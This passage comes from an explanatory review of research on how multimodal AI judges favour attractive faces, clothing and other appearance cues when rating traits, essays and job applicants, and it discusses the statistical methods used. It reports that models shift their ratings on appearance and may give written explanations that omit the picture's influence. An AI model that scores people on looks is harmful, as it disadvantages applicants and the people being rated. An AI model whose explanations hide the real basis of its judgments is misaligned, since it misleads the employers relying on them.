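So removing the error can reduce accuracy somewhat. The loss is probably very small for academic ability. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, describes an experiment by Talamas and colleagues in which people who saw students' faces expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but attractiveness didn't correlate with the students' actual performance.

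### How edited pairs mislead

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one image that are meant to differ only in the cue under test. This is the closest a researcher can get to the definition, but image editors rarely change only that cue.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tried to vary only the race and gender of the people shown. They took 48 photographs of people at work and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. The editor had to keep the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age the same. It could adjust hair or accessories only where the new face would otherwise look implausible. In a quality check, 97.9 per cent of the images showed the intended race and gender.

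That check confirms that the intended change happened, but not that everything else stayed the same. Chen and colleagues separately tested whether changes in expression and some other editing flaws could explain their results, and concluded that they couldn't. But the editor wasn't required to preserve attractiveness. If it tended to make some groups better looking, part of the measured race or gender effect would be an effect of looks. Studies of attractiveness have the same problem in reverse, since a more attractive version of a face may also be younger, more feminine or sharper.

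Chen and colleagues asked each two-image question in both orders and dropped 19.2 per cent of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer and less often because it changed its choice when the images swapped places. The comparisons where the choice changed were probably the closest calls, so dropping them can make a weak preference look stronger than it is. The direction of the preference also depended on the question. Models tended to pick the male version as the higher earner and the female version as the person they'd feel more comfortable approaching, so a test with one question would have shown only one of these preferences.

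Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for imperfect edits in text. They tested it on an effect that is almost certainly zero, the effect of starting a film review with a vowel on a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, so a simple comparison of averages made vowels appear to lower the reward.

Rewriting each review to start with a different kind of letter didn't fix this, because the language model that did the rewriting also corrected the typos. One review that started with a vowel scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had the model rewrite that version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them gave the correct effect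 of zero.

A researcher could edit a face to look plainer, edit the result to look attractive again, and compare the two edited images. If the editor slightly blurs every image, both will be blurred. However, the method assumes that unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and with faces they often aren't. An editor that makes people more attractive by removing wrinkles will make them plainer by adding some, so the two images will also differ in apparent age. The researcher therefore has to ask people to rate the age, gender and sharpness of both images, and keep only the pairs that match.

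Reber and colleagues point out that adding an attribute to items that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from items that have it. In the older human experiments, most of the effect of attractiveness was a penalty for being unattractive. To look for this pattern in a model, a researcher can edit an average face to make one version more attractive and another less attractive.

### Comparing against a second run

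Even a perfectly matched pair will sometimes get two different scores by chance. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, therefore reran language-model judges on the unchanged input as well as the altered one. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the input is unchanged, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the alteration. If a judge keeps 85 per cent of its verdicts when a face changes and 87 per cent when nothing changes, the face accounts for few of the changed verdicts.

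Lee and colleagues use a measure without this comparison built in. If y is the first score and ŷ is the score after an irrelevant change, on a scale from 1 to 10, then each pair receives:

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The measure gives 0.8 to a score that moves from 6 to 7, and also to one that moves from 6 to 5. A judge that always adds a point for an attractive face therefore gets the same result as one that moves the score up or down a point at random. The measure shows how stable the scores are, but not whether the judge prefers anything.

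For harmless changes to an image, Lee and colleagues report average ratios of 0.889 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.842 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus seems more sensitive, and the real difference is probably larger than the gap between these averages. Gemini's scores have a variance of 0.6 between runs, compared with 0.2 for Opus. If the denominator is typically about 7 and the variation is roughly normal, this variation alone would produce averages of about 0.88 for Gemini and 0.93 for Opus. Gemini's result is therefore about what we would see if the changes had no effect on it, whereas Opus probably did react to them. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much a second run can change the interpretation.

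### Correlations between rubric scores

Some researchers look for a halo without changing any image. Like Thorndike, they ask a judge to rate several qualities and check whether the ratings agree too closely. Psychologists have had trouble with this method for decades. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992) found that the field had no agreed definition of halo, and *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcomes in applied research.

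You might expect ratings at least to correlate more when the real qualities do. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested this with videotaped performances and found only a small effect, which took extreme differences in the real correlations to show up reliably. The observed correlation can even be lower than the real one when raters do have a halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* attributes this to inaccurate ratings. If each rating also contains random error with variance e, the formula from the discussion of Thorndike becomes:

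r = (ρ + h) / (1 + h + e)

With a true correlation ρ of 0.5, a general impression h of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.41. Someone who compared 0.41 with 0.5 would conclude there was no halo.

The halo effect persists in the language models that Sunkavalli tested as essay markers. The raw correlations between a model's marks for different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers do well on several criteria. After he used a Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, the remaining correlations averaged 0.26. The average was 0.15 for trained human raters on a different set of essays, so the models seemed to have a stronger halo effect.

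He then had the models mark the same essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and fitted one Rasch model to all the marks. On one set of essays, the models' median halo value was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59, so the models' apparent excess had disappeared on both sets. The human raters' marks hadn't changed between the two analyses, but their halo values had risen from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Halo values therefore can't be compared across studies that use different essays or calibrations.

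Changing how the model gives its marks is more informative. When Sunkavalli asked for each criterion in a separate request, the median correlation between marks fell from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. The essays were the same, so giving the marks together probably caused about half of the original correlation. But even this result isn't evidence about attractiveness, because a model's impression of the grammar can affect its mark for the argument even if the author's photograph has no effect.

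### Significant differences can be tiny

Many studies test a judge on a long list of traits and report how many differences are statistically significant. A significant difference is one that would be unlikely if the true effect were zero, but it can still be too small to matter.

Suppose an attractive face adds 0.05 points to a ten-point score, and the judge is as noisy as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The standard error over 100 pairs is then about 0.18 points, so a study of that size would miss the effect. With the same judge and 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.018, so the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero and counts as significant. The number of significant differences can also be too high, since a researcher who tests 40 traits at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about two from a judge with no bias.

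The p-values in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* are evidence that people rank attractive faces higher, but they don't measure how strong that preference is. The study's 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real faces with each other, so flaws in the generated images couldn't explain the result. Participants ranked the faces they found attractive higher both when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when told to judge by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The threefold difference between these p-values doesn't mean the preference was three times as strong under the aesthetic instructions. A direct comparison found that it was stronger (p = 0.028), but that p-value doesn't measure by how much.

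An effect size is more useful, whether in points, in standard deviations or in the number of decisions that change.

### What a bonus of 0.2 does

Suppose half of the candidates are attractive and half are plain, and quality in both halves follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge measures quality perfectly but adds 0.2 to every attractive candidate's score.

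Take one attractive and one plain candidate at random, and let D be the attractive candidate's quality minus the plain candidate's. D has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.414. The judge picks the wrong person when the attractive candidate is worse, but by less than the bonus. With Φ(z) as the share of a standard normal distribution below z:

P(−0.2 < D < 0) = Φ(0.2 / 1.414) − Φ(0) = 0.556 − 0.500 = 0.056

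The judge therefore gets about 5.6 per cent of these pairs wrong. With a bonus of 0.37, the average effect that Hosoda and colleagues found in human hiring experiments, it would get about 10 per cent wrong.

Now suppose the judge selects the top tenth of all candidates. A plain candidate needs a quality above some cut-off t, and an attractive one needs only t − 0.2. The cut-off has to let through a tenth of the whole pool:

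½ [1 − Φ(t)] + ½ [1 − Φ(t − 0.2)] = 0.10

Trying different values gives t ≈ 1.388. The judge then selects 1 − Φ(1.388) = 8.3 per cent of plain candidates and 1 − Φ(1.188) = 11.7 per cent of attractive ones. The ratio is about 0.70. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination.

Of the 100 people selected from 1,000 candidates, 59 would be attractive and 41 plain, instead of 50 of each. The average quality of those selected would fall only from 1.755 to 1.746, because each plain candidate who loses a place loses it to someone almost as good. An employer therefore can't rule out the bias by checking that its new hires perform well.

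The gap grows as selection gets stricter, because the number of candidates falls steeply towards the top of the distribution and a small bonus has more effect there. If the judge selects only the top 1%, the ratio drops to about 0.59. Random error in the scores narrows the gap, because it makes the bonus smaller relative to the overall spread. If that error has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio for the top 10% rises to about 0.78. The judge would then make many more mistakes in total, but most of them would be unrelated to looks.

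## Judging character and status from a photograph

A photograph of a face is poor evidence of honesty, but multimodal models will often judge honesty from one when asked. Two large studies edited pictures of people to measure how much appearance affects models' judgments of them. One found a halo effect for almost every trait. The other found that appearance strongly affects whether a model calls someone stylish or wealthy, but hardly affects whether it calls them honest, loyal or trustworthy.

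### Seven models and a beauty filter

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, reused the 462 pairs of original and filtered faces that people had rated in the 2024 filter study. They showed the images one at a time to seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Phi 3.5 and Pixtral. The people in the photographs all wear the same clothes and have neutral expressions.

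The researchers asked 91 questions about each image: 39 about jobs, 41 about traits and 11 about circumstances such as wealth. In a typical prompt, they asked the model for its best estimate of whether the person was (a) confident or (b) insecure, and told it to reply only with a letter. They used four versions of each question, varying the order of the options and of the letters in the instruction, and ran each version with three random seeds. This produced 12 answers per image and question, and about seven million in total.

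The score for image x on question i is the average of those answers:

φᵢ(x) = (1/3) Σₖ (1/4) Σⱼ SCSᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ

Here j is the version of the question and k is the seed. SCS is 1 if the model picks the option the researchers marked in advance (for a trait, usually the positive one) and 0 if it picks the other. If a model calls a woman confident in 5 of 12 answers about her original photograph and in 9 of 12 about the filtered one, her score rises from 0.42 to 0.75.

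For every question and model, the researchers compared the 462 original scores with the 462 filtered ones using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They counted an attractiveness bias whenever p was below 0.01. The table gives the share of questions with a bias, averaged over the seven models.

| Type of question | Questions | Share with a bias |
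|---|---|---|
| Jobs stereotyped by gender (pilot or flight attendant) | 19 | 73.7% |
| Jobs stereotyped by race (bus driver or pilot) | 12 | 79.8% |
| Jobs where looks may help (model or make-up artist) | 8 | 91.1% |
| Positive or negative traits (trustworthy or untrustworthy) | 33 | 92.6% |
| Other traits and hobbies (geek or jock) | 8 | 71.4% |
| Immigration and city or country life | 4 | 89.3% |
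| Wealth and housing | 5 | 85.7% |
| Education and religion | 2 | 64.3% |
| All questions | 91 | 83.8% |

The abstract gives higher figures, 86.2 per cent for all questions and 94.8 per cent for positive and negative traits, but the published results table supports 83.8 and 92.6. The abstract's trait figure probably uses a looser significance threshold. A preprint of the same study, *Uncovering an Attractiveness Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), lists all 231 trait tests (33 traits in seven models). Of these, 214 are significant at p < 0.01 (92.6 per cent) and 219 at p < 0.05 (94.8 per cent). In four of the 214, the filtered faces did worse, so 210 of the 231 tests (90.9 per cent) show a significant halo effect.

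This result doesn't estimate the bias for traits in general, because Gulati and colleagues deliberately looked for traits likely to show it. They did this partly by searching a list of 374 words for those closest in meaning to words such as "beautiful" or "ugly". The 33 traits also leave out intelligence, which appears only in a separate question about whether the person is intelligent or possessive.

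### How far the answers moved

Each significant difference counts as one halo effect, even if it is tiny. When the model Qwen2 chose between "accepting" and "racist", its average score was 0.98 for the original faces and 0.99 for the filtered ones. When it chose between "confident" and "insecure", the score rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

The size of the effect varies in the preprint's average scores. The table gives the filtered score minus the original score, in percentage points, for 10 of the 33 traits.

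| Choice | Average shift | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or insecure | +35 | +27 to +47 |
| Professional or amateur | +30 | +10 to +50 |
| Chic or outdated | +29 | +7 to +45 |
| Outgoing or shy | +21 | +14 to +30 |
| Friendly or hostile | +21 | +15 to +26 |
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy | +16 | +8 to +31 |
| Loving or cold | +15 | +7 to +24 |
| Gentle or harsh | +8 | +4 to +12 |
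| Honest or sleazy | +4 | −2 to +11 |
| Obedient or unruly | 0 | −4 to +4 |

The filter moves about a third of the answers from "insecure" to "confident", but only about one in 25 from "sleazy" to "honest". Some shifts may be small because the scores were already high. Phi 3.5, for example, labelled nearly everyone calm rather than raging, with or without the filter. That doesn't explain the small shift for obedience, because several models' scores were near the middle of the scale and still hardly moved.

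### Gender, age and race

The models' answers also differed significantly by the gender of the person pictured in 76 per cent of questions, by age in 69 per cent and by race in 62 per cent. For example, Pixtral chose "pilot" over "flight attendant" in 77 per cent of its answers about men and 6 per cent of its answers about women, a wider gap than the filter produced for any of the 33 traits. For jobs stereotyped by gender, every significant difference followed the stereotype.

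Race had a less consistent effect on jobs. Gulati and colleagues compared the two racial groups associated with each pair of jobs and found a significant difference in 35.7 per cent of tests. Of those differences, 93.3 per cent followed the stereotype. The models were most likely to call Indian people immigrants or foreign and least likely to describe white people that way.

In all seven models, the filter changed answers about women more than answers about men. Women's looks may affect the models' answers more, but part of the difference may come from a stronger edit, because human raters also thought the filter had improved women more. The attractiveness bias also tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for older people, which may partly have the same cause, since the filter had improved middle-aged faces the most. A fairer comparison would divide each group's shift in answers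 by its gain in rated attractiveness.

The bias was weaker for Asian and Black faces than for those of other groups. Filtering also widened the gender gaps in five models, narrowed the racial gaps in three and the age gaps in one. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the filter makes faces of different races look more alike and people look younger, so some of the shifts in the table may come from looking younger.

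### Suits, beards and lipstick

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of a person's appearance matter. They generated 500 faces of average-looking people without make-up, covering three age groups, two genders, five ethnic groups and three body types. An image editor then made about 50 versions of each face, each with one change, such as a beard, acne or a business suit. The researchers checked 90 per cent of the images by hand, accepted 98 per cent of those and regenerated the rest.

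After dropping changes that were hard to see or nearly duplicated others, they tested 15,726 images on six open models. Each model chose between 25 pairs of descriptions, again giving 12 answers per image and pair. This time φ is the share of valid answers that pick the favourable description. For an edited image x_v made from a base image x_b, the change on question i is:

Δᵢ(x_v) = φᵢ(x_v) − φᵢ(x_b)

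The signed bias shift is the average of Δ over all the faces and questions. It runs from −1 to +1. If a suit takes a man from 6 favourable answers out of 12 to 8, Δ is +0.17 for that man and question. These are the average shifts for some of the edits:

| Edit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Business clothes | +0.117 | +0.111 |
| Full beard | +0.075 | – |
| Red lipstick | – | +0.068 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.048 | +0.043 |
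| Heavy make-up | – | +0.036 |
| Light make-up | – | +0.008 |
| Streetwear | −0.030 | −0.044 |
| Messy hair | −0.053 | −0.069 |
| Acne | −0.063 | −0.047 |

Worn or distressed clothes had the largest effect, about −0.17 for young and middle-aged people. The average effect of clothing was only +0.046, because the gains from suits and the losses from worn clothes partly cancelled out. About 15 of the 34 edits accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total change, and hair colour had little effect.

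The same clothes can affect scores differently depending on the wearer's age. Smart casual clothes raised young people's scores by 0.082 and elderly people's by 0.173. Streetwear lowered young people's scores but slightly raised elderly people's.

Body type wasn't one of the edits, so Kolli and colleagues compared thin, normal and obese base faces with each other. The standard deviation of the groups' average scores, averaged over the questions, was 0.069 for body type and 0.075 for age, compared with 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. The models described obese and elderly people less favourably. Business clothes raised the scores of obese people by 0.167 and those of thin people by 0.094. The obese group may have gained more partly because it started lower and had more room to rise.

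Unfavourable cues had larger effects than favourable ones. Ignoring direction, the typical shift was 0.167 for worn clothes and 0.121 for business clothes. Messy hair had 5.5 times the effect of slicked-back hair, although messy hair may be easier to notice.

Framing could also affect the clothing scores, because the base images show only the head and shoulders while the clothing images show the whole body. Casual clothes are a better baseline because those images are also full-length. Among young adults, casual clothes scored +0.021, business clothes +0.085 and worn clothes −0.174. Business clothes therefore scored 0.064 higher than casual clothes, while worn clothes scored 0.195 lower, a difference about three times as large. This asymmetry is larger than in the comparison that Kolli and colleagues report.

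The effect of appearance depended most on the question. Averaged over all edits, the shift was +0.244 for "stylish" and +0.114 for "wealthy", but close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". Kolli and colleagues call this semantic alignment bias, meaning that appearance matters most for qualities people associate with appearance.

Not all of these shifts are errors. Someone who changes into a well-cut suit is more stylishly dressed, and clothes are some evidence of wealth, though weak evidence for any one person. Lowering someone's competence score because of acne is much harder to defend.

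### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Kolli and colleagues tested two generations of Google's Gemma models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Across the 25 questions, the two models' shifts correlated at 0.75, so the same questions tended to be sensitive in both. But the slope was only 0.39, which means that where one question moved 10 points more than another in Gemma 3, it moved about 4 points more in Gemma 4. Effects on questions about wealth and style shrank by 42 per cent in Gemma 4, and those on personality questions by up to 58 per cent. Changes of at least 0.25 made up 30 per cent of the total in Gemma 3 and 13 per cent in Gemma 4.

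Gemma 4 may react less than Gemma 3 because it was trained better or because it is smaller. It uses only about 4 billion parameters at a time, while Gemma 3 has 12 billion, and a smaller model may pick up less detail from the picture. Kolli and colleagues say that larger models show weaker effects, but the larger Gemma model showed the stronger effect, and the other models show no clear trend. Pixtral, with 12 billion parameters, had the largest average shift of the six, and Qwen3, with 8 billion, had the smallest.

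### A general halo or a narrow one

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found very little effect on honesty, judged by the size of the shift rather than its statistical significance. They still disagree about trustworthiness, which rose by 16 points in the first study and hardly moved in the second, and about personality traits such as confidence.

The statistical test in the first study can't explain this. Kruskal–Wallis treats the original and filtered scores as if they came from unrelated people, although each person appears in both groups. For a difference between two averages over n pairs, the standard error is:

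σ √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. An unpaired test treats ρ as zero. With σ at 0.3, ρ at 0.5 and 462 pairs, the standard error is 0.014, but an unpaired test would use 0.020. A rank test behaves similarly, so a paired version would probably have found a larger number of statistically significant differences. The choice of test doesn't affect the average scores, which are where the studies differ.

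The most likely explanation is that the beauty filter changes the face itself, while most of the edits in *StylisticBias* add something to the face without changing its features. A model could show a strong halo effect for attractive faces and still not trust a man more for wearing glasses.

The filter may also have changed people's apparent expressions. On average, it moved 21 per cent of the models' answers from "sad" to "happy", so part of the 16-point shift in trustworthiness may come from people looking happier.

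The averages also hide some effects. The near-zero figure for trustworthiness averages the effects of suits, worn clothes, piercings and hair colours. If suits raised trust by 10 points and worn clothes lowered it by 10, they would cancel. When Kolli and colleagues averaged the sizes of the shifts, ignoring direction, answers about wealth and style still shifted at least twice as much as answers about honesty, loyalty and similar traits, so the difference between traits is real. But an average over dozens of mostly minor edits will look small next to the effect of one strong filter.

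Sampling settings may matter as well. Kolli and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.2, whereas Gulati and colleagues used each model's default settings. Temperature T raises the odds of one answer over another to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 would call one face trustworthy 85 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. At 0.2, both figures round to 100 per cent. If the probabilities are 48 and 52 per cent instead, they become about 40 and 60 per cent, and the gap grows from 4 points to 20. A low temperature therefore hides shifts in judgments the model is fairly sure about and exaggerates shifts in nearly even ones. If the models in *StylisticBias* leaned heavily towards calling people honest rather than fraudulent, the experiment could have missed a real effect on honesty.

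Newer models probably explain only part of the disagreement. Gemma 4 reacts less than Gemma 3, but both studies tested Pixtral. In the first study, the filter raised the trustworthiness score Pixtral gave by 20 points.

On balance, the evidence supports a halo effect across many traits, though its size varies greatly. The filter experiment tests attractiveness more directly, so its large shifts in confidence and professionalism ratings deserve more weight than the small average shifts linked to clothes and accessories. The effect on trustworthiness is unclear because the filter may have changed facial expressions.

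Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in real photographs to change race and gender. A better test could use the same method to change attractiveness while keeping the expression and clothes fixed. Showing each version of the face in two outfits would give four images of each person, all framed alike, so the effects of face and clothing could be compared directly.

### Comparison with people

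The models' halo effect varied by trait in a way similar to the human one. In Eagly and colleagues' meta-analysis, looks had their largest effect on judgments of social competence and only a small effect on judgments of integrity. Looks likewise changed the models' ratings for "confident" and "outgoing" a lot and their ratings for "honest" very little.

The models depart from this pattern on kindness. People in those older experiments hardly expected attractive people to care more about others, but the filter raised the models' scores for "loving" by 15 points and for "gentle" by 8. The images themselves could explain the increase, since human raters also found the filtered faces happier and more trustworthy. Those raters used a seven-point scale, so the results don't show whether the halo effect is stronger in the models than in people.

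The larger effect of worn clothes and messy hair is consistent with evidence from humans that the penalty for looking bad is larger than the benefit of looking good. The filter study can't test this for faces because it doesn't include photos altered to make each person look worse than in the original.

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that multimodal models systematically overrate facial attractiveness. Overrating every face by the same amount wouldn't by itself produce a halo effect, because the differences between faces would stay the same.

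### Would the model have answered?

Both experiments force the model to choose, so they may create judgments it would otherwise have declined to make. Gulati and colleagues note that GPT-4 often refuses to answer when shown a single face. The prompt in *StylisticBias* states that there is no correct or preferred answer, partly to discourage refusals.

Gulati and colleagues reply that users expect answers from these general-purpose models, so a bias will appear whether or not the developer designed the model for forced choices. They also left out a neutral option because it would have made the bias harder to measure.

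This is a good reply when the user's system requires an answer. If an employer's software requires a score for professionalism, the model must give one, and its bias towards attractive faces will affect the score. The reply is less convincing for everyday use. A model that declines 95 per cent of such questions does less harm than one that answers them all, even if both favour attractive faces when they do answer.

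Kolli and colleagues exclude refusals from the score, which makes it misleading if the model refuses more often for some images than others, for example when someone looks poor. Researchers could offer "can't tell" as a third option and report both how often the model chooses it and how the other answers shift.

Neither of the two main studies tested commercial models. Gulati and colleagues excluded them partly because the licences on the photographs forbid sending the images to outside services. Kolli and colleagues used synthetic faces, which avoid that problem, but also chose only open models. They cite a 2025 study by Zhao and Yamasaki that made single changes to images and tested closed models. The largest model in either main study has 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how strongly a face affects the output of the leading commercial models of late 2026.

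### Where the association could come from

Kolli and colleagues measured the effects of appearance without trying to explain them. Gulati and colleagues suggest that models learn the association from images of people paired with descriptions. If captions use words such as "confident" and "successful" more often for good-looking people, a model trained to connect pictures with text will learn that link even if no one intends it to.

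Image generators provide some support for this. In his doctoral thesis, Gulati found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was significantly more likely to draw attractive people when the prompt contained positive trait words. That model learned from captioned images, so the link can arise without chatbot training. But this is only indirect evidence about models that describe people, because an image generator is a different kind of model and works in the opposite direction, from words to faces.

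Human feedback could strengthen the association later in training. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* shows that people choosing between AI-generated images favour attractive faces, and the people who label training data for multimodal models may share this preference. Training could also hide the bias without removing it. Gulati and colleagues cite research on text models in which human feedback reduced openly stated biases much more than implicit ones. A model trained this way might refuse to say that attractive people are more competent, yet still give them higher scores.

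To separate these causes, researchers could run the same face pairs through a model at each stage of its training. If the image encoder already places filtered faces closer to "confident" than the originals, the association was there before the model learned to follow instructions. If the shift appears only after training on human feedback, the people giving the feedback are the more likely source. Molmo, one of the seven models in the filter study, would suit this test because its developers released both the model and its training data, so researchers could also measure how the training captions describe attractive and plain people.

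## Ranking job applicants

A model that ranks job applicants usually has a résumé as well as a photograph, so if the photograph still changes its ratings, the effect is closer to the strong version of the halo effect. Kim and colleagues tested models for this in the résumé experiment that kept the applicant's face the same and changed the scene around it.

### Three jobs and 3,000 pictures

Kim and colleagues invented a transport start-up with openings for a user-interface designer, a backend developer and a regulatory affairs specialist. GPT-4o wrote two résumés for each job, one of medium quality and one weak. The weak designer résumé lists a sociology degree and a six-month internship at a print shop, though the job calls for five years' experience. The researchers left out excellent résumés because they alone could have decided the outcome.

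Each model read the job description and a résumé, then gave ten ratings from 1 to 5, which were added up for a total between 10 and 50. Two ratings were about education, three about skills, two about experience and three about personal qualities such as collaboration and cultural fit. The models also explained their ratings in writing.

The pictures cover 25 settings, such as a studio portrait, a whiteboard session, a park bench and a kitchen. Each setting has 20 pictures for each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women), for a total of 3,000.

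The image generator didn't always keep a person's face the same across settings. To limit the differences, Kim and colleagues made all the faces good-looking. They had GPT-4o check each picture and kept only faces with, for example, low or moderate facial fat, no wrinkles beyond fine lines, and an overall aesthetic rating of "superior". Because the experiment has no plain faces, it can't test whether a model prefers an attractive applicant to a plain one, only whether it prefers an applicant on a rooftop to the same applicant in a kitchen.

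### What the pictures changed

The table shows the change in total score, averaged over five settings, when a model sees a picture as well as the résumé.

| Model | Formal portrait | At work | Casual | Outdoor hobby | Indoor hobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.3 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.6 | +4.4 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +4.3 |
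| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −1.0 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The largest increase was 5.7 points, when LLaVA-OneVision 72B was given a formal portrait taken on a rooftop. But this model added at least 3.5 points for every setting, including snowboarding. InternVL2.5 26B subtracted between 0.6 and 0.8 points for every setting. These steady shifts suggest that the models respond mainly to the presence of a picture, or of a good-looking person, and less to the setting. A control picture with no person in it would have helped separate these explanations.

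Comparing settings with each other avoids this problem, since every setting includes a picture and a good-looking face. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring settings is about 2.2 points for LLaVA-OneVision 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. By this measure, the model with the largest headline effect is no more sensitive to the setting than the other two. GPT-4o gave its highest scores to applicants pictured in an office and its lowest to applicants pictured cooking. Qwen2-VL 7B did almost the reverse, giving lower scores for formal portraits and higher scores for outdoor hobbies, so an applicant couldn't choose one picture that would get a high score from every model.

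Education ratings changed least in four of the eight models, including both versions of GPT-4o, probably because the résumé states the applicant's degree, which leaves little to guess. In LLaVA-OneVision 72B, by contrast, the rooftop portrait raised education ratings by 0.77 points per question, more than it raised ratings for skills, experience or personal qualities. This is clearly an error, since a photo's setting doesn't change what the applicant studied.

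Other increases are easier to defend. One of the three skills questions asks for an "overall professional impression", and its scale mentions the applicant's appearance, so a portrait in formal clothes is arguably relevant. The skills questions together account for about 0.78 of the 1.66 points that GPT-4o added for a studio portrait, so this one question could explain nearly half of the increase.

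Kim and colleagues also gave text models written descriptions of the applicant's hobbies, and these mostly had less effect than pictures. GPT-4o's largest increase was 1.0 point, for rock climbing. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, deducted 4.7 points when the applicant described a passion for baking, even though the researchers had asked for descriptions that made the applicant sound driven and successful.

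The results by race and gender are less reliable. Kim and colleagues report that LLaVA-OneVision 7B favoured men over women, by 0.13 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 among white ones. But in the tables behind this comparison, the model adds between 3.0 and 6.2 points for a picture, while in the main results it never adds more than 2.8, so the two sets of results can't share a baseline.

### The mediation test

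Kim and colleagues count a change in score as a halo effect only if the model's written explanation contains evidence that irrelevant information entered its reasoning.

They split the explanation into clauses and use a language model to measure how similar each clause is to each part of the résumé. If sᵢ is the highest similarity for clause i, the irrelevance score of an explanation with N clauses is:

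I = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)²

A clause that closely repeats the résumé adds almost nothing to an explanation's irrelevance score. For example, an explanation with two clauses whose similarities to the résumé are 0.8 and 0.4 has a score of (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20.

The next step is a mediation analysis of how much of the picture's effect passes through this score. Let X be 1 if the model saw a picture and 0 if it didn't, let M be the irrelevance score and let Y be the total rating. The analysis fits two equations:

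M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + cX + bM + e₂

Here i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are error terms. The picture changes the irrelevance score by a, and each unit of irrelevance changes the rating by b, so the indirect effect is ab. The direct effect is c, and the total effect is ab + c.

Kim and colleagues call the result a halo effect only if it meets three conditions:

1. The total effect is statistically significant.
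2. The indirect effect is statistically significant.
3. The direct effect is not statistically significant.

If the direct effect is also significant, they call the result partial mediation and don't count it.

This definition classifies some results oddly. With a studio portrait, GPT-4o's score rose by 1.66 points, which counts as a halo effect, but GPT-4o-mini's larger rise of 2.57 points doesn't. The paper doesn't report which condition GPT-4o-mini failed, but either likely answer is a problem for the definition.

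GPT-4o-mini may have failed the test for a halo effect because its direct effect was significant. The third condition treats a failure to detect a direct effect as proof that there isn't one, so the result can depend on the amount of data. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's increase consisted of an indirect effect of 1.50 and a significant direct effect of 1.07, while GPT-4o's consisted of 1.20 and 0.46, with a standard error of 0.30 on the 0.46. GPT-4o's direct effect is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so its smaller increase counts as a halo effect. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.15 and the same 0.46 would become significant. GPT-4o's increase would then no longer count as a halo effect, although the model hadn't changed.

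Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have raised the rating without mentioning anything irrelevant in its explanation, and the indirect effect would then be close to zero. That would be worse for an employer, who would read a justification based only on the résumé and have no reason to suspect that the picture mattered. The test would miss this because it relies on the judge's own account, which was also unreliable in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

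The questionnaire puts the explanation after the ten ratings. If the models answered in that order, the explanation can't have caused the ratings. It might still reveal what influenced them, or it might only describe the picture.

The classification isn't stable either. Kim and colleagues made 120 silent five-second clips of a white man in a remote interview, in an office, a café or a house. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points, similar to its increases for formal portraits, but this time all three settings counted as halo effects. Among the pictures, the results table marks one GPT-4o-mini increase as a halo effect (2.17 points for an applicant giving a presentation), although according to the text the model showed none.

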